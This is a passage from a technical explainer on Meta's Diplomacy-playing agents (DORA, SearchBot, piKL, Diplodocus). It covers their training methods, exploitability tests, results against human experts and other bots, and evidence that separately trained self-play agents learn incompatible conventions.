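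V(s) ← (1 − α) × V(s) + α × [r(s) + γ × Σ σ(a) × V(f(s, a))].

Here α is the learning rate, r(s) is any reward received in the position, γ discounts later results, and the sum runs over all combinations of the candidates. The only reward is the result of the game, so DORA gets no reward for capturing centers along the way. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.60 for France, but the equilibrium is worth 0.50. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discount, the estimate falls to 0.59.

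DORA corrects each of the value network's estimates using its estimates for positions one turn later, so the network first learns to recognize positions just before a win, then the positions that lead to those, and so on. This is slow at the start, so DORA begins with a short phase in which the value network predicts the final result directly and the candidates are random legal orders.

The proposal network learns to suggest orders as often as the equilibrium uses them. Training reduces

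policy loss = −Σ σ(a) × log π(a),

added up over both players, where π(a) is the probability that the network gives to a player's orders a. In the Munich example, the equilibrium attacks Munich 57% of the time. If the network gave that attack only 20%, France's part of the loss would be 1.02. It is lowest, at 0.68, when the network's probabilities match the equilibrium's.

Bakhtin and colleagues call the whole procedure deep Nash value iteration. Like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, it uses search during self-play to produce training targets for a policy network and a value network. But AlphaZero searches many moves deep and trains its value network on final results, whereas DORA searches one turn and trains its value network on that network's own estimates for the next turn.

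Bakhtin and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of DORA reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. That version stores a separate value for every position, considers all legal orders, visits every position infinitely often and gradually lowers its learning rate. DORA does none of these things, so the proof gives good reason to expect the method to work with two players but doesn't guarantee anything about the finished agent.

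### Finding orders the network would miss

The proposal network can only learn from orders that become candidates. If it gives an excellent set of orders almost no probability, the program will probably never try that set, so the network won't learn to propose it more often.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position from a game between an early version of the agent, playing France, and a human playing Austria. France had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's centers. None of the candidate moves for Austria could both drive the army out and cut off its escape to the east, so the agent rated France's position very highly.

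The human players quickly saw that the agent, playing France, could lose its army in Tyrolia. Two of Austria's possible sets of orders would drive that army out and leave Piedmont as its only retreat. But the agent was moving another army from Marseilles to Piedmont, which blocked the retreat, so France had to disband the army from Tyrolia.

Austria's six units had 17, 6, 8, 18, 18 and 16 possible orders, which multiply to more than 4.2 million combinations. Bakhtin and colleagues estimate the chance of randomly picking one of the two right combinations at roughly one in a million. About 400,000 of the combinations have orders that fit together, but it is practical to check only about 1,000 per turn during training, so the chance of finding a right one is still below 1%.

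DORA's solution is based on double oracle, an older method for games with too many options to list. The method starts with a few options per player and computes an equilibrium among them. It then finds each player's best response among all options, adds it, and computes a new equilibrium. Finding a single best response takes much less computation than computing an equilibrium over all options.

Since even the full list is too long in Diplomacy, DORA searches a pool of 1,000 alternatives for one player at a time. To make each alternative, the program takes a set of orders that the current equilibrium often uses, picks a random place on the map, and gives random new orders to that player's units next to it. The program then looks for the alternative a′ with the highest

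Σ σ(b) × V(f(s, a′, b)),

where b stands for the opponent's orders and σ(b) for their equilibrium probability. If the best alternative is worth at least 0.04 more than the current strategy, it joins the candidates. The search goes back and forth between the players for at most six rounds, and stops early if neither player finds an improvement.

These local changes help because a good plan usually needs only a few new orders, and the units that have to work together are usually close to each other. Suppose four of Austria's six units already have the right orders, and only the units in Vienna and Trieste need new ones. With 18 possible orders each, those two units have 324 combinations, compared with 4.2 million for all six.

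If the new orders remain in the equilibrium, the proposal network learns to suggest them by itself. This happened with the Tyrolia position, where the final DORA found the Austrian reply without extra search during play. Extra search at that point would also have come too late for France, which should have avoided the position.

Bakhtin and colleagues measured how much the step helps by training versions of the agent with and without it and comparing their Elo ratings, which estimate strength from game results.

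| Double-oracle step in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 927 |
| Completely random alternatives | 956 |
| Local changes to good orders | 1023 |

Each rating has a standard error of 13. A 96-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 63% in head-to-head games, so local changes made a clear difference. Random alternatives had only a small effect.

The design of the networks mattered even more. Replacing the graph-based network of earlier Diplomacy agents with a transformer, making it larger, and separating the value and proposal networks raised the rating from 898 to 1123. DORA's strength therefore comes from both better networks and better exploration. But in a 2022 comparison of several training methods, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that DORA needs the double-oracle step to perform well because it starts from scratch.

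### The matches against human experts

Bakhtin and colleagues invited top France vs. Austria players from webDiplomacy to play DORA, and five accepted. The site's ratings for the variant ranked them 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th. They could play as many practice games as they liked before the official ones, which gave them a chance to look for weaknesses. DORA played 13 official games as each country. Bakhtin and colleagues report these average scores, with standard errors:

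| | DORA as Austria | DORA as France | All 26 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 100% | 73% ± 12% | 87% ± 6% |
| After variance reduction | 89% ± 5% | 66% ± 7% | 78% ± 4% |

France is much harder to play than Austria. A player in *France vs Austria Bot Challenge* counted about 19,400 games, of which Austria won 53.7% and France 39.7%, with 6.7% drawn. Counting a draw as half a win, France averages about 43%. Bakhtin and colleagues often saw France win only about a third of the games between agents of similar strength. DORA's 66% as France may therefore be more impressive than its perfect record as Austria.

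The lower row of the table corrects for luck in DORA's own random choices. In the Munich example, suppose DORA plays France and has a 60% chance of attacking Munich and a 40% chance of attacking Berlin, while the human guards Berlin. DORA's average result is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. If it happens to pick Munich, it gets 2 points, all due to luck.

In the real matches, the program made this calculation every turn, using the value network's estimates in place of points. It then subtracted the total from the game result:

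corrected result = R − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T),

where R is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and δₜ is the luck on turn t. The luck averages out to zero over many draws, even if the value network's estimates are bad, so the correction doesn't favor DORA. Bad estimates would only make it less useful. In informal test matches it cut the variance roughly in half. The researchers had committed to using it before they put together the human results, and it lowered DORA's score by nine points, which means that DORA had been fairly lucky.

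The corrected 78% is still seven standard errors above an even score. None of the five players had a winning record against DORA, although none played enough games for their individual result to be reliable. The sample is small but gives strong evidence that DORA was better than these experts as a group.

Results from public games on webDiplomacy are more mixed. When Meta's team put an early bot for the two-player variant on the site in November 2020, players beat it within hours and pointed out serious mistakes, some of which may have come from a bug that the team then fixed. By the end of January 2021, according to *France vs Austria Bot Challenge*, the site's bot had won its last 34 games as Austria, though two players beat it soon afterward. Because the bot changed over time, these games can't replace the official matches as evidence.

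The same caution applies to a record of 15 wins and 20 losses in *Austria vs Bots* (2023), another webDiplomacy thread. The site's developer had loaded the stored model that looked most like DORA but wasn't sure it was the right one. After he matched the settings to the paper, a player who had beaten the earlier setup struggled.

### Why DORA didn't need human games

With only one opponent, DORA has no ally whose habits it needs to know. An exact equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, including people who learned to play in a completely different way.

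This guarantee alone would explain only why DORA doesn't lose. In *France vs Austria Bot Challenge*, a member of Meta's team wrote that the goal was a bot that would always win more than it lost. Another player objected that an unbeatable strategy may only break even, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researcher agreed, but pointed out that in a complicated game it can be hard to find the best responses to an equilibrium. A human who picks a worse order loses ground, even though the equilibrium player isn't trying to exploit mistakes. DORA's results fit this explanation, since it doesn't adapt to its opponent.

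With two players, there is no ally to confuse, so an unfamiliar style can even be an advantage. One player in the thread thought that humans playing Austria tend to simplify messy positions, which loses some efficiency and helps France catch up. The site's bot never did this.

Training the two-player agent from scratch took 192 graphics processors around a week, with four used to train the networks and the rest to play games. Human games might have shortened the training, but the agent reached its final strength without them.

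### How an agent can beat experts and still be exploitable

DORA only approximates an equilibrium. To test how far off it is, Bakhtin and colleagues froze DORA and trained exploiters to beat it. The strongest exploiter starts with copies of DORA's two networks and continues with almost the same training, except that regret matching adjusts only the exploiter's strategy, while the opponent always plays as DORA would. The exploiter therefore learns a best response to DORA instead of an equilibrium.

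In a second version, the proposal network stays fixed and only the value network learns. A third exploiter uses an actor-critic method, which treats DORA as part of the environment and learns from game results. The table shows how often each exploiter won. In its last column, DORA also ran the double-oracle step during play, with a larger pool of 10,000 alternatives.

| Exploiter | Against DORA | Against DORA with double oracle in play |
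|---|---|---|
| Started from DORA, both networks learn | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| Started from DORA, only the value network learns | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| Actor-critic | 77.0% | Not tested |

A copy of DORA would average 50% against DORA, so an exploiter that wins 90.5% gains about 40 percentage points. DORA's true exploitability could be higher, because a better exploiter might exist.

The exploiter in the second row has fixed proposals, so it can only use orders that DORA's own network would suggest, yet it still wins about two-thirds of the time. DORA must therefore evaluate some positions incorrectly or choose too predictably among those orders. The exploiter that can also learn new proposals does far better, so much of the weakness probably comes from good orders that DORA's network doesn't suggest. The double-oracle step finds some of these orders during play, which would explain why it lowers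 the exploiters' scores by about five points.

All this is compatible with DORA beating the best humans, because its win rate against people reflects only the replies that people actually find. The exploiter had a whole training run against an opponent that never changed. Before each turn, it also received information that no human had, in the form of three samples of the probabilities that DORA's search assigned to DORA's orders, and it played against their average. DORA then drew its actual orders from a fourth, independent run of the search, so the exploiter had an estimate of DORA's probabilities but not its exact orders.

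Small weaknesses like this add up over a game. Suppose a game comes down to a series of even guesses, and the first player to get three guesses ahead wins. A player who guesses right 60% of the time wins 77% of these games, and one who guesses right 68% of the time wins 91%. An exploiter could therefore reach scores like those in the table without predicting DORA perfectly on any one turn.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two more reasons not to be surprised. In Go, some superhuman programs beat other superhuman programs nearly every time, even without training specifically against them, so a program can be better than humans and still have a lot of room to improve. In games with simultaneous moves, exploiting a fixed opponent is also much easier than being hard to exploit. The exploiter can always play whatever works best against DORA, while DORA has to balance the probabilities of its orders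 against every possible opponent.

Humans can also learn to exploit a bot to some extent. One webDiplomacy regular, who had hardly played the variant against people, wrote in March 2021 that the site's bot had simply trained him in ways to exploit it. That bot was probably not the final DORA. The five experts had unlimited practice against DORA itself and still lost, so any weaknesses they found were not enough.

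The exploiters played only France vs. Austria, so their win rates don't apply to seven-player DORA, which has smaller networks and came from a separate training run. An exploiter's wins in the two-player game come directly from weaknesses in DORA's play, while scores in the seven-player game can also be affected by a poor fit between the players.

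## DORA with seven players: results against other programs

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues also trained DORA for the full seven-player game, again without data from human games. They tested it against DipNet and SearchBot, an earlier Meta agent that adds a one-turn search to a human imitation model. A single DipNet or SearchBot scored almost nothing against six copies of DORA. But a single DORA scored less than an even one-seventh share against six SearchBots, and two separately trained versions of DORA each did badly in games with the other.

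### What changed in training

The training loop stayed the same, but every step takes more computation with seven players. If each player has 50 candidate sets of orders, two players can combine them in 2,500 ways, and seven players in about 780 billion (50⁷).

Regret matching copes with this because each round uses only one draw per player. The program compares a player's 50 candidates against what the other six happened to draw, so a round takes about 7 × 50 = 350 evaluations. The value network's training target is harder, because it's an average over all combinations. For seven players, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with an average over a sample. If a₁ to a_K are K combinations drawn from the equilibrium, then

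Σ σ(a) × V(f(s, a)) ≈ (1/K) × [V(f(s, a₁)) + … + V(f(s, a_K))].

This is right on average but noisier. When the double-oracle step searches for a better reply for one player, it also samples the other six players' orders.

Even with these shortcuts, games took four to five times as long as in France vs. Austria, and computing each equilibrium took about three times as many operations. The double-oracle step slowed down even more, because it had to check seven players and was more likely to find an improvement for at least one of them, in which case it needed another iteration. The researchers therefore trained without it at first and added it later. They also used smaller networks, with five layers instead of ten.

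Adding the double-oracle step late in training seems to have helped a lot. An agent trained from scratch for 300,000 updates without the step averaged 13.6% against six DipNets and 3.5% against six SearchBots. After another 60,000 updates with the step, it averaged 21.9% and 8.0%. No comparison run continued without the step, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training. The final DORA trained for 600,000 updates.

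DORA also looks further ahead in test games than in training. In training, the value network evaluates the position right after the orders, whereas in test games the program first simulates two more movement turns, using DORA's policy network to choose every player's orders, and then applies the value network. Gray and colleagues had found that such rollouts made SearchBot stronger, but the rollouts were too slow to use in DORA's training.

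DORA chooses its orders as if the other six players were also DORAs. It draws their candidate orders from its own proposal network, and its rollouts assume they will keep playing as DORA would. If a neighbor is a SearchBot, DORA may support a move that another DORA would make but a SearchBot wouldn't. SearchBot's search, by contrast, relies on a model trained to imitate humans, so its predictions should be better for human-like neighbors than for DORAs.

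### The one-versus-six results

To make the comparison fairer, Bakhtin and colleagues gave DORA the same search settings as SearchBot. They also retrained DipNet and SearchBot on human games using DORA's type of network, to check whether the newer design explained the results. The table shows the lone agent's average score and its standard error.

| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
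|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% ± 0.4% | 0.0% ± 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% ± 2.6% | – | 1.1% ± 0.4% |
| DORA | 22.8% ± 2.2% | 11.0% ± 1.5% | – |
| DipNet, retrained | 23.4% ± 2.2% | 2.1% ± 0.7% | 0.0% ± 0.0% |
| SearchBot, retrained | 48.1% ± 2.6% | 13.9% ± 1.7% | 0.5% ± 0.3% |

The network design doesn't explain why outsiders lose to six DORAs, because the retrained SearchBot did no better among them than the original.

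DORA averaged 11.0% against six SearchBots, about two standard errors below the even share of 14.3%, while the SearchBots averaged 14.8% each. DORA is probably a little worse than a SearchBot in these games, but not helpless.

Against six DipNets, DORA scores well above an even share, but only about as well as the retrained DipNet, which imitates humans and does no search. SearchBot scores more than twice as much as DORA. Against six SearchBots, though, DORA scores about five times as much as the retrained DipNet. Perhaps DORA defends itself well against strong opponents but gets little help from human-like neighbors. It could also be bad at punishing the kinds of mistakes that DipNet makes.

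### Weak, or a poor fit?

A lone program can score near zero against six copies of another because it is weaker, because it doesn't share their conventions, or both. DipNet scores only 0.8% among six SearchBots because it is much weaker, even though both programs learned from human games. SearchBot's 1.1% among six DORAs is therefore not strong evidence, on its own, of a clash of conventions.

However, DORA does not win easily when it is alone among six SearchBots, as it should if it were simply much stronger than SearchBot.

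A simple model shows how badly they disagree. Suppose that each player's expected share of the score is proportional to its strength, as in the type of rating that Bakhtin and colleagues used in 2022 to rank players in a tournament. If the lone agent has strength a and the six others have strength b each, then

lone agent's score = a / (a + 6b).

If that score is p, the model also predicts the result of the reverse test:

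reverse score = (1 − p) / (1 + 35p).

The next table applies this to four pairs. One pair includes a program that Gray and colleagues built to play the best reply to SearchBot's imitation model. That program scores almost the same as DORA when each plays against six SearchBots.

| A alone among six B | A's score | Predicted score of one B among six A | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-reply program among SearchBots | 11.1% | 18.2% | 17.2% |
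| SearchBot among DipNets | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| DORA among SearchBots | 11.0% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| DORA among DipNets | 22.8% | 8.6% | 0.0% |

The prediction is almost exactly right for the best-reply program but off by a factor of 17 for DORA. For SearchBot to score 1.1%, DORA would have to be about 15 times as strong as SearchBot, and it should then score 71% among six SearchBots. No single measure of strength comes close to fitting both results.

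The best-reply program and SearchBot use the same human imitation model, so they probably predict similar play from their neighbors. DORA shares nothing with either of them. This fits the idea of incompatible conventions, but the model based on that idea is crude, and it misses the result for DipNet and SearchBot by a factor of more than three. An outsider can therefore do worse against a group of identical copies than the model predicts, even when all the programs learned from humans.

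### Two DORAs that differ only in their random seed

A better test would remove the differences in strength and training method. Bakhtin and colleagues came close by training DORA a second time with a different random seed, which determines the random choices in a run, such as the networks' starting values. They then played one copy of the agent from each run against six copies of the agent from the other.

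| Lone agent | Six others | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, original run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, original run | 3.2% ± 0.7% |

Both scores are below 14.3%, by about seven and sixteen standard errors. If the two agents differed only in strength, one score should be above 14.3% and the other below.

This result is the clearest evidence that DORA learned conventions that other players don't share. Neither agent saw any human games, so differences between human and machine play can't explain the low scores. The second run may have scored only 3.2% because it was weak, but then the original DORA should have done well against six copies of it, and it averaged only 7.5%. The original run is probably the stronger of the two, because it scored higher when playing alone and six copies of it conceded less to a lone opponent.

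Separate training alone doesn't always cause such a loss. The retrained SearchBot scored 13.9% when playing with six original SearchBots, close to an equal share of 14.3%. DeepMind's agents from different training runs also lost at most about a point and a half, though under draw-size scoring. All of those programs started from human games, which seem to have given them common habits, while the two DORAs had no such common start.

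The mismatch probably comes from what the networks learned rather than from the search. Gray and colleagues tested whether separate runs of regret matching on the same turn produce incompatible orders, and found that the average of two runs was about as close to an equilibrium as either run alone. But those runs used the same networks, while two separately trained DORAs have different candidate orders and value estimates for the same position.

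The example of two allies attacking one province shows how such a difference could build up. If one run settles on "West moves", its value network learns that the position is worth 3 points to West and 2 to East, while the network in a run that settles on "East moves" learns the reverse. The two runs then also differ in which earlier orders are worth playing to reach that position, and so on back toward the opening.

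Two runs show that a mismatch can happen, but not how often it happens or how many different styles DORA could learn. Bakhtin and colleagues also give no scores for the second run against DipNet or SearchBot, so there is no independent check of its strength.

A low score may also result from misjudged positions rather than a failed alliance. The lone agent faces six unfamiliar players, whereas each of the others faces only one, so it may reach positions that rarely came up in its own training and misjudge them. This would lower both scores even if no support order was wasted. Counting how often a DORA from one run makes the move that a DORA from the other run supports would help to separate the two explanations, but the published results include only the scores.

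In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta cite the two runs as a reason not to rely on games against copies of one opponent. They instead filled all seven seats at random from a group of eight baseline programs plus the agent they were testing, and kept the games in which that agent appeared. A retrained DORA averaged 13% ± 1% in these games. Mixing the opponents largely removes the advantage of six identical copies, but all eight baselines build on human games, so an agent that doesn't share human conventions is still at a disadvantage.

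### Did DORA reach an equilibrium?

Bakhtin and colleagues explain their results by saying that DORA and the human-derived agents play different equilibria. But regret matching is not guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium with seven players, even for a single turn.

The proof for DORA's value learning requires every one-turn game to have an adversarial equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which no player loses anything if the others change their strategies together. Every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game meets this condition, but with seven players it almost certainly fails, because six players can always hurt the seventh by ganging up. Different equilibria can also have different values, so the value network's training target depends on which one regret matching finds.

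Seven-player DORA may be close to an equilibrium even without a guarantee. Measuring its exploitability, averaged over the seven seats, would show how close. Gray and colleagues tried something similar with SearchBot. It needed at least a minute per turn, far too slow for training an exploiter, so they trained a faster network to imitate it. An exploiter then scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues report exploiters only for two-player DORA, which was highly exploitable even though the theory supports the method for two players. It would be surprising if seven-player DORA were much closer to an exact equilibrium.

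In the results section, Bakhtin and colleagues say that the scores are "consistent with" DORA converging roughly to an equilibrium very different from the human one. In the conclusion, they say they "show" that it approximates such an equilibrium. The evidence supports only the weaker claim. The case for incompatible conventions doesn't depend on the stronger one, because seven DORAs can share a habit about who attacks and who supports even if a clever opponent could exploit them in other ways.

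### The case that self-play alone may not be enough

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude from these results that self-play from scratch may not be enough for superhuman performance in seven-player Diplomacy, unlike in six-player poker. This conclusion depends on several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

One explanation is that Diplomacy has several good but incompatible ways to play. The two-ally example shows why this is possible, and the test with two seeds makes it likely. "No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch" calls its results the first strong evidence of multiple equilibria in Diplomacy, but "multiple incompatible styles" would be safer because nobody measured how close either run is to an equilibrium.

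Self-play must also settle on one of these styles for reasons unrelated to humans, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Changing the random seed was enough to produce a different style, and so was starting from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DNVI-NPU, an agent that started from human games and learned by a method similar to DORA's, and it scored only 3.2% against six DORAs.

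The argument also depends on DORA playing its own style well. Otherwise its low score among SearchBots could just mean that it plays badly. Bakhtin and colleagues rely on the results of six DORAs against one outsider, but agents with strong shared habits could hold an outsider to a low score without being especially skilled. Two-player DORA beat experts, so it is plausible that the seven-player version has decent tactics too. But the two-player version was a separate agent with larger networks, and it had no allies to deal with.

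The claim that DORA's style does badly among humans is based on games with SearchBot and DipNet, because the paper has no seven-player games with humans. The paper concludes that a lone DORA does not exceed an average level among human-derived agents. This is true among SearchBots, but among DipNets it scores 22.8%, above an even share of 14.3%. When DORA later played with people, it averaged 13%, close to an even share.

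Finally, more self-play must not solve the problem. In theory it shouldn't, as in the two-ally example, but scores among six SearchBots were still rising. They went from 3.5% to 8.0% when the double-oracle step was added, then to 11.0% for the final DORA, though the last increase is small enough to be chance. None of these gains used human games, so at least part of DORA's earlier shortfall was probably ordinary weakness that more training could fix. It is unclear from these experiments whether a longer run with larger networks would have passed 14.3% or leveled off below it.

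## Agents kept close to human play: SearchBot, piKL and Diplodocus

Self-play can move an agent away from human play even when its training starts from human games. Meta's researchers therefore also tried using human games after the start of training, first to predict how a game will continue and later to penalize departures from human habits. This led to SearchBot in 2020, the search method piKL in 2021 and the agent Diplodocus in 2022.

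### SearchBot: one turn of search, then human play

SearchBot builds on an imitation model that Gray and colleagues trained on 46,148 games from webDiplomacy. They used only the orders of players with above-average ratings, but included those players' losing games. Paquette and colleagues had trained DipNet only on players who finished with at least seven centers. That filter makes sense for a model that only has to play well, but a search also needs predictions of what players do when they are about to lose.

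On each turn, SearchBot goes through these steps:

1. The imitation model lists the likeliest sets of orders for every player, usually five for each unit the player has. A power with three units gets 15 candidates.
2. To evaluate a combination of orders, the program plays out the next two or three movement turns, with the imitation model choosing everyone's orders. A value network trained on human games then estimates each player's final score.
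3. Regret matching uses these estimates to look for an equilibrium among the candidates.
4. SearchBot draws its own orders from the probabilities in the last round of regret matching.

SearchBot thus models every player as calculating carefully this turn and then playing like an ordinary human for the rest of the game. Nobody plays like that, but the assumption keeps the search short and makes its estimates depend on how humans continue the game. SearchBot also never trains on its own games, so it can't drift away from human play as a self-play agent can.

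The single turn of search raises the average against six DipNets from 20.2% for the imitation model alone to 51.1% for SearchBot. Playing out more than three or four turns in step 2 brought no further gain.

But the search can still move SearchBot away from human play on the current turn. Gray and colleagues report one search on the opening turn in which Turkey's three leading options differ only in where the army in Smyrna goes. The imitation model sends it to Constantinople 62% of the time and to Armenia, on Russia's border, 25% of the time. The search estimates that Armenia leads to a final score of 13.8% and Constantinople to 12.8%. Although the difference is only one percentage point, SearchBot chooses Armenia 83% of the time and Constantinople only 3%. A Russian player used to human opponents would face a hostile Turkey far more often than usual.

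### SearchBot's games with people

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, each against six humans, with 16 wins, 43 draws and 57 losses. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The hosts of the games chose the scoring system, usually draw-size scoring. If all games had used sum-of-squares scoring, the average would have been 30.9%. SearchBot ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site's Ghost-Rating, which accounts for opponents' strength.

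SearchBot's result was the first strong one for any agent in the full game with people, although the 901 players were not all experts. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of games, so the score covers more than one version of SearchBot.

Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same program. Together they played 35 games against each program, five with each country.

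| Six copies of | Human expert's average score |
|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% |
| SearchBot's imitation model | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

With each country, the experts played SearchBot last, so they had already practiced against the weaker programs. They still scored nothing against it except as France, where they averaged 40%.

Strength alone seems enough to explain this result. The simple strength model that failed so badly for DORA predicts that if an agent scores 30.9% alone among six humans, a lone human among six copies of that agent will score 5.8%. The experts scored 5.7%. The match is so close that it must be partly luck, since there were only 35 games and the experts were presumably better than SearchBot's usual opponents. But the result shows no sign of the pattern seen with the two DORAs, where each did badly among copies of the other.

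A trained exploiter scored at least 42% against an imitation of SearchBot, better than the experts did, but SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit than the imitation. An exploiter scored at least 54% against the human imitation model.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of SearchBot's games with humans. In one, he thought SearchBot, as Russia, had successfully signaled an alliance to Turkey. In another, SearchBot played France and kept attacking Germany when it needed to help Italy stop a player who was about to win. Goff gave that game 2 out of 10 and partly blamed SearchBot for the loss.

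Gray and colleagues had noticed the same weakness. They suggest that the candidates sometimes include no orders that would stop the leader, because players have many units late in the game and so many possible combinations of orders. Human records also cover fewer positions of this kind. Another possible cause, more to do with cooperation, is that the network's only inputs are the board and the latest orders, so it may not predict well how a neighbor will react to being attacked.

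### piKL: a penalty for leaving human play

In the Turkish opening, SearchBot abandoned the usual human move for an estimated gain of one point. The estimate could easily be off by that much, and the unusual move may also alienate a potential ally. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed piKL, a search method that requires a larger gain the further it departs from human play.

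The method compares a player's policy π, its probabilities for the different orders, with a fixed anchor policy τ, which is a human imitation model. If u is player i's expected score, the player maximizes

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the others. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

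D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The penalty is zero if the player copies the anchor policy exactly, and it grows quickly if the player often chooses orders that humans rarely choose. The number λ scales the penalty.

Suppose Turkey has only the three options for its Smyrna army, and rescale the imitation model's probabilities to add up to 100%. Armenia then has a probability of 28.9%. A Turkey that always goes to Armenia has a divergence of log(1/0.289), or 1.24, and expects about 0.7 points more than one that copies the human mix. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 12.4 points, far more than the gain. With λ = 0.001, it is only 0.12 points, so going to Armenia is worthwhile.

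To find the best mix, piKL uses a relative of regret matching called hedge, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with how well it has done so far. In the notation that Bakhtin and colleagues used in 2022, the probability of option a in round t is proportional to

exp{ [Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + λ × log τ(a)] / (κₜ₋₁ + λ) }.

Here Q is the average score that the option would have earned against the other players' orders in earlier rounds. The number κ makes the early rounds more random and shrinks toward zero. If the estimates settle down, the result is simply

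π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

The method multiplies each option's human probability by a factor that depends on the option's estimated score. The table applies this formula to Turkey's opening, using fixed score estimates from SearchBot's search. In a real search, the estimates would change as the other players adjusted.

| Smyrna army goes to | Estimated score | Human share | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
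|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 13.8% | 28.9% | 31.0% | 53.1% | 100.0% |
| Ankara | 12.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Constantinople | 12.8% | 70.4% | 68.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |

Turkey plays almost exactly like the humans in the data when the penalty is high and always picks the option with the highest estimate when it is low.

Rare orders need a much larger advantage to become as likely as common ones. Humans choose Constantinople about 95 times as often as Ankara, so Ankara becomes equally likely only if its estimate is higher by λ × log 95. That is 45.5 points at λ = 0.1, but less than half a point at λ = 0.001. A high penalty rules out nearly everything humans don't do, including good moves they have never considered.

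Jacob and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, piKL's long-run divergence from the anchor policy is at most the range of possible scores divided by λ. This limit is loose, since it allows a divergence of 10 at λ = 0.1, and a policy of always going to Armenia has a divergence of only 1.24. The method's experimental results are therefore more informative than this limit.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well piKL predicted orders in 226 human games that the imitation model had not seen. They also had each version play 700 games against six copies of the imitation model. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better.

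They then drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs. piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, and regret matching with the same networks and no penalty averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. SearchBot, which uses regret matching with older networks, averaged only 13.4%, so most of piKL's lead over it came from better networks. The penalty had a clearer benefit in keeping the agent closer to human play without making it weaker.

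### Diplodocus: many possible penalties

A single value of λ has to serve both for predicting human players' moves and for choosing the agent's own. A high penalty is good for prediction, but a low one is better for winning. Humans also differ from one another, and the same person may copy a familiar opening on one turn and calculate carefully on the next.

Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with this by giving piKL a set of penalties instead of one. In each round of the search, the program draws a random penalty for each player and uses it to compute that player's policy. This prepares the agent for players ranging from near-copies of the imitation model to those who care almost only about their score. The agent always uses a low penalty when it chooses its own orders, but the search assumes that the other players expect it to behave like anyone else.

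In test games, the penalties on the first turn are 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 and 0.32, all equally likely, and the agent plays with 0.01. If the estimates in the Turkish example stay the same, the agent expects another player's Turkey to go to Armenia about 37% of the time and would go there 53% of the time as Turkey itself, compared with 29% for humans. On later turns the penalties range from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the agent plays with 0.0001, which is too low to bring its own choices much closer to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues set higher penalties on the first turn so that the agent would vary its openings, as humans do.

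The method also works inside self-play. Diplodocus learns in nearly the same way as DORA, with these changes:

- Both networks start as imitation models, trained on about 46,000 human games.
- The new search replaces regret matching, and its anchor policy stays fixed throughout training.
- The copies choose their orders with randomly drawn penalties. The policy network learns from all of them, so it keeps proposing human-like orders along with stronger ones.
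- There is no double-oracle step, because the researchers found that the human anchor and the mix of penalties already provided enough variety.

Diplodocus has two versions. Diplodocus-High trains with penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. Both use the same search in test games, so they differ only in what their networks learned.

Starting training with human games doesn't stop self-play copies from later abandoning human conventions. In the two-ally example, they may switch from "East moves" to the opposite convention. The fixed anchor solves this problem. In Diplodocus's training, some copies always play with a high penalty for departing from the anchor, so they keep moving from the east. The other copies still meet these human-like partners late in training, so training still rewards them for responding well to the human convention.

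A low penalty doesn't prevent the agent from following human conventions. If the agent plays West and expects East to move 90% of the time, it gets 1.8 points on average by supporting and 0.3 by moving, so it supports. But it supports only because that scores more points, so it can still learn to exploit a neighbor's goodwill. The method should therefore produce an agent that understands its human allies but may not treat them well.

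The new search did little or no better than ordinary hedge when it was used only in test games, with networks trained on human games alone. It raised scores a lot when the networks came from self-play that had used the same search. The value network from self-play probably matters here, since it has learned what positions are worth when strong and human-like players continue from them.

### BRBot: the best response to an imitation model

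For comparison with Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues built BRBot by training a best response to an imitation model, which may seem a simpler way to play well with humans. In each training game, one player maximized its score without any penalty, and the other six followed the imitation model.

The weakness of this approach is that an imitation model makes blunders that humans usually avoid. Take an invented example in which a neighbor can guard a supply center or leave it open. Attacking the center gains BRBot 10 points if it is open and costs 5 points if it is guarded. The imitation model leaves it open 40% of the time, so BRBot expects

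0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1 point

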